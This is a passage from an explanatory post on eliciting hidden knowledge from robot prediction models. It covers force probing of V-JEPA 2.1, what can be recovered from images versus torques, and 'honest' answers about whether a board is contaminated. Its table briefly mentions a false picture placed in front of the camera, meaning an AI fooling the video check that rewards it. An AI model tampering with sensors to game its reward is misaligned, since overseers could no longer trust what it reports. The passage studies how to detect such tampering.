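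Training directly on force measurements was more effective. Training V-JEPA 2.1 this way on the robot recordings raised the share of variation in force that a probe could explain from 10 to 23 percent. Without further training, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the force in the gripper recordings also rose, from 0.03 to 0.21. The videos therefore contained some evidence of force that the probe couldn't get from the original model. The original model may not have extracted this evidence, or it may have represented it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

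### Unreported and absent knowledge

If a model represents a hard squeeze but its answer leaves it out, a better question or probe may recover it. If the evidence is in the model's input but the model hasn't learned to use it, more training may help, as it did with force. If the input contains no evidence of the outcome, neither approach will work.

If a model receives only images, o, its internal activity is a function of them, h = f(o). A probe g then gives g(f(o)), which is another image score, so it can't distinguish boards that look the same. If the model also receives joint torques, x, its internal activity is f(o, x), which can differ between two squeezes that look the same.

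| Hidden outcome | What the model receives | What elicitation could recover |
|---|---|---|
| A hard squeeze that leaves no mark | Images and joint torques | The squeeze, if the model represents it |
| A hard squeeze that leaves no mark | Images only | Probably the contact, but little about the force |
| A false picture in front of the camera | Images and the robot's planned actions | The tampering, if the model uses it to predict the picture |
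| Salmonella on a disinfected board | Video of the cleaning | How often boards cleaned this way are contaminated |
| A weak disinfectant in an ordinary bottle | Video of the cleaning | Nothing about this bottle's strength |

An honest answer, as Friedl and colleagues define it, can be wrong about the cases that matter. In the original cutting board example, an honest model that had seen only the cleaning would call every disinfected board safe, including the one in twenty that was still contaminated. If asked for a probability, it would give 0.95 each time, the same score the video reward already gives.

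Elicitation would be more useful if the robot had only wiped the board. A person who saw the final picture might think the board was safe, but a model that knew the robot had only wiped it could answer that it probably wasn't. The model would need to have learned what wiping does to bacteria, from laboratory results or text about food hygiene. It still couldn't identify the one wiped board in five that was safe.

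A model given the right sensor readings may still fail to represent what they reveal. Training it only to predict camera images doesn't reward it for tracking a squeeze that never changes the picture. Training it to also predict later torques or a photograph of the bruise the next day is more likely to reward that tracking. *PSR* (2026) uses this approach for robots by training a model to forecast how contact will develop.

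A model can also fail to use information in its text input. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) tests video generators on 30 scenarios in which the text specifies a property that the first frame can't show, such as an object's mass or a liquid's thickness. A generator that relies on appearance may show a thick liquid pouring like water. If a robot's prediction model similarly failed to use a note in its input that the disinfectant had expired, its answer about whether the board is safe would not reflect that fact.
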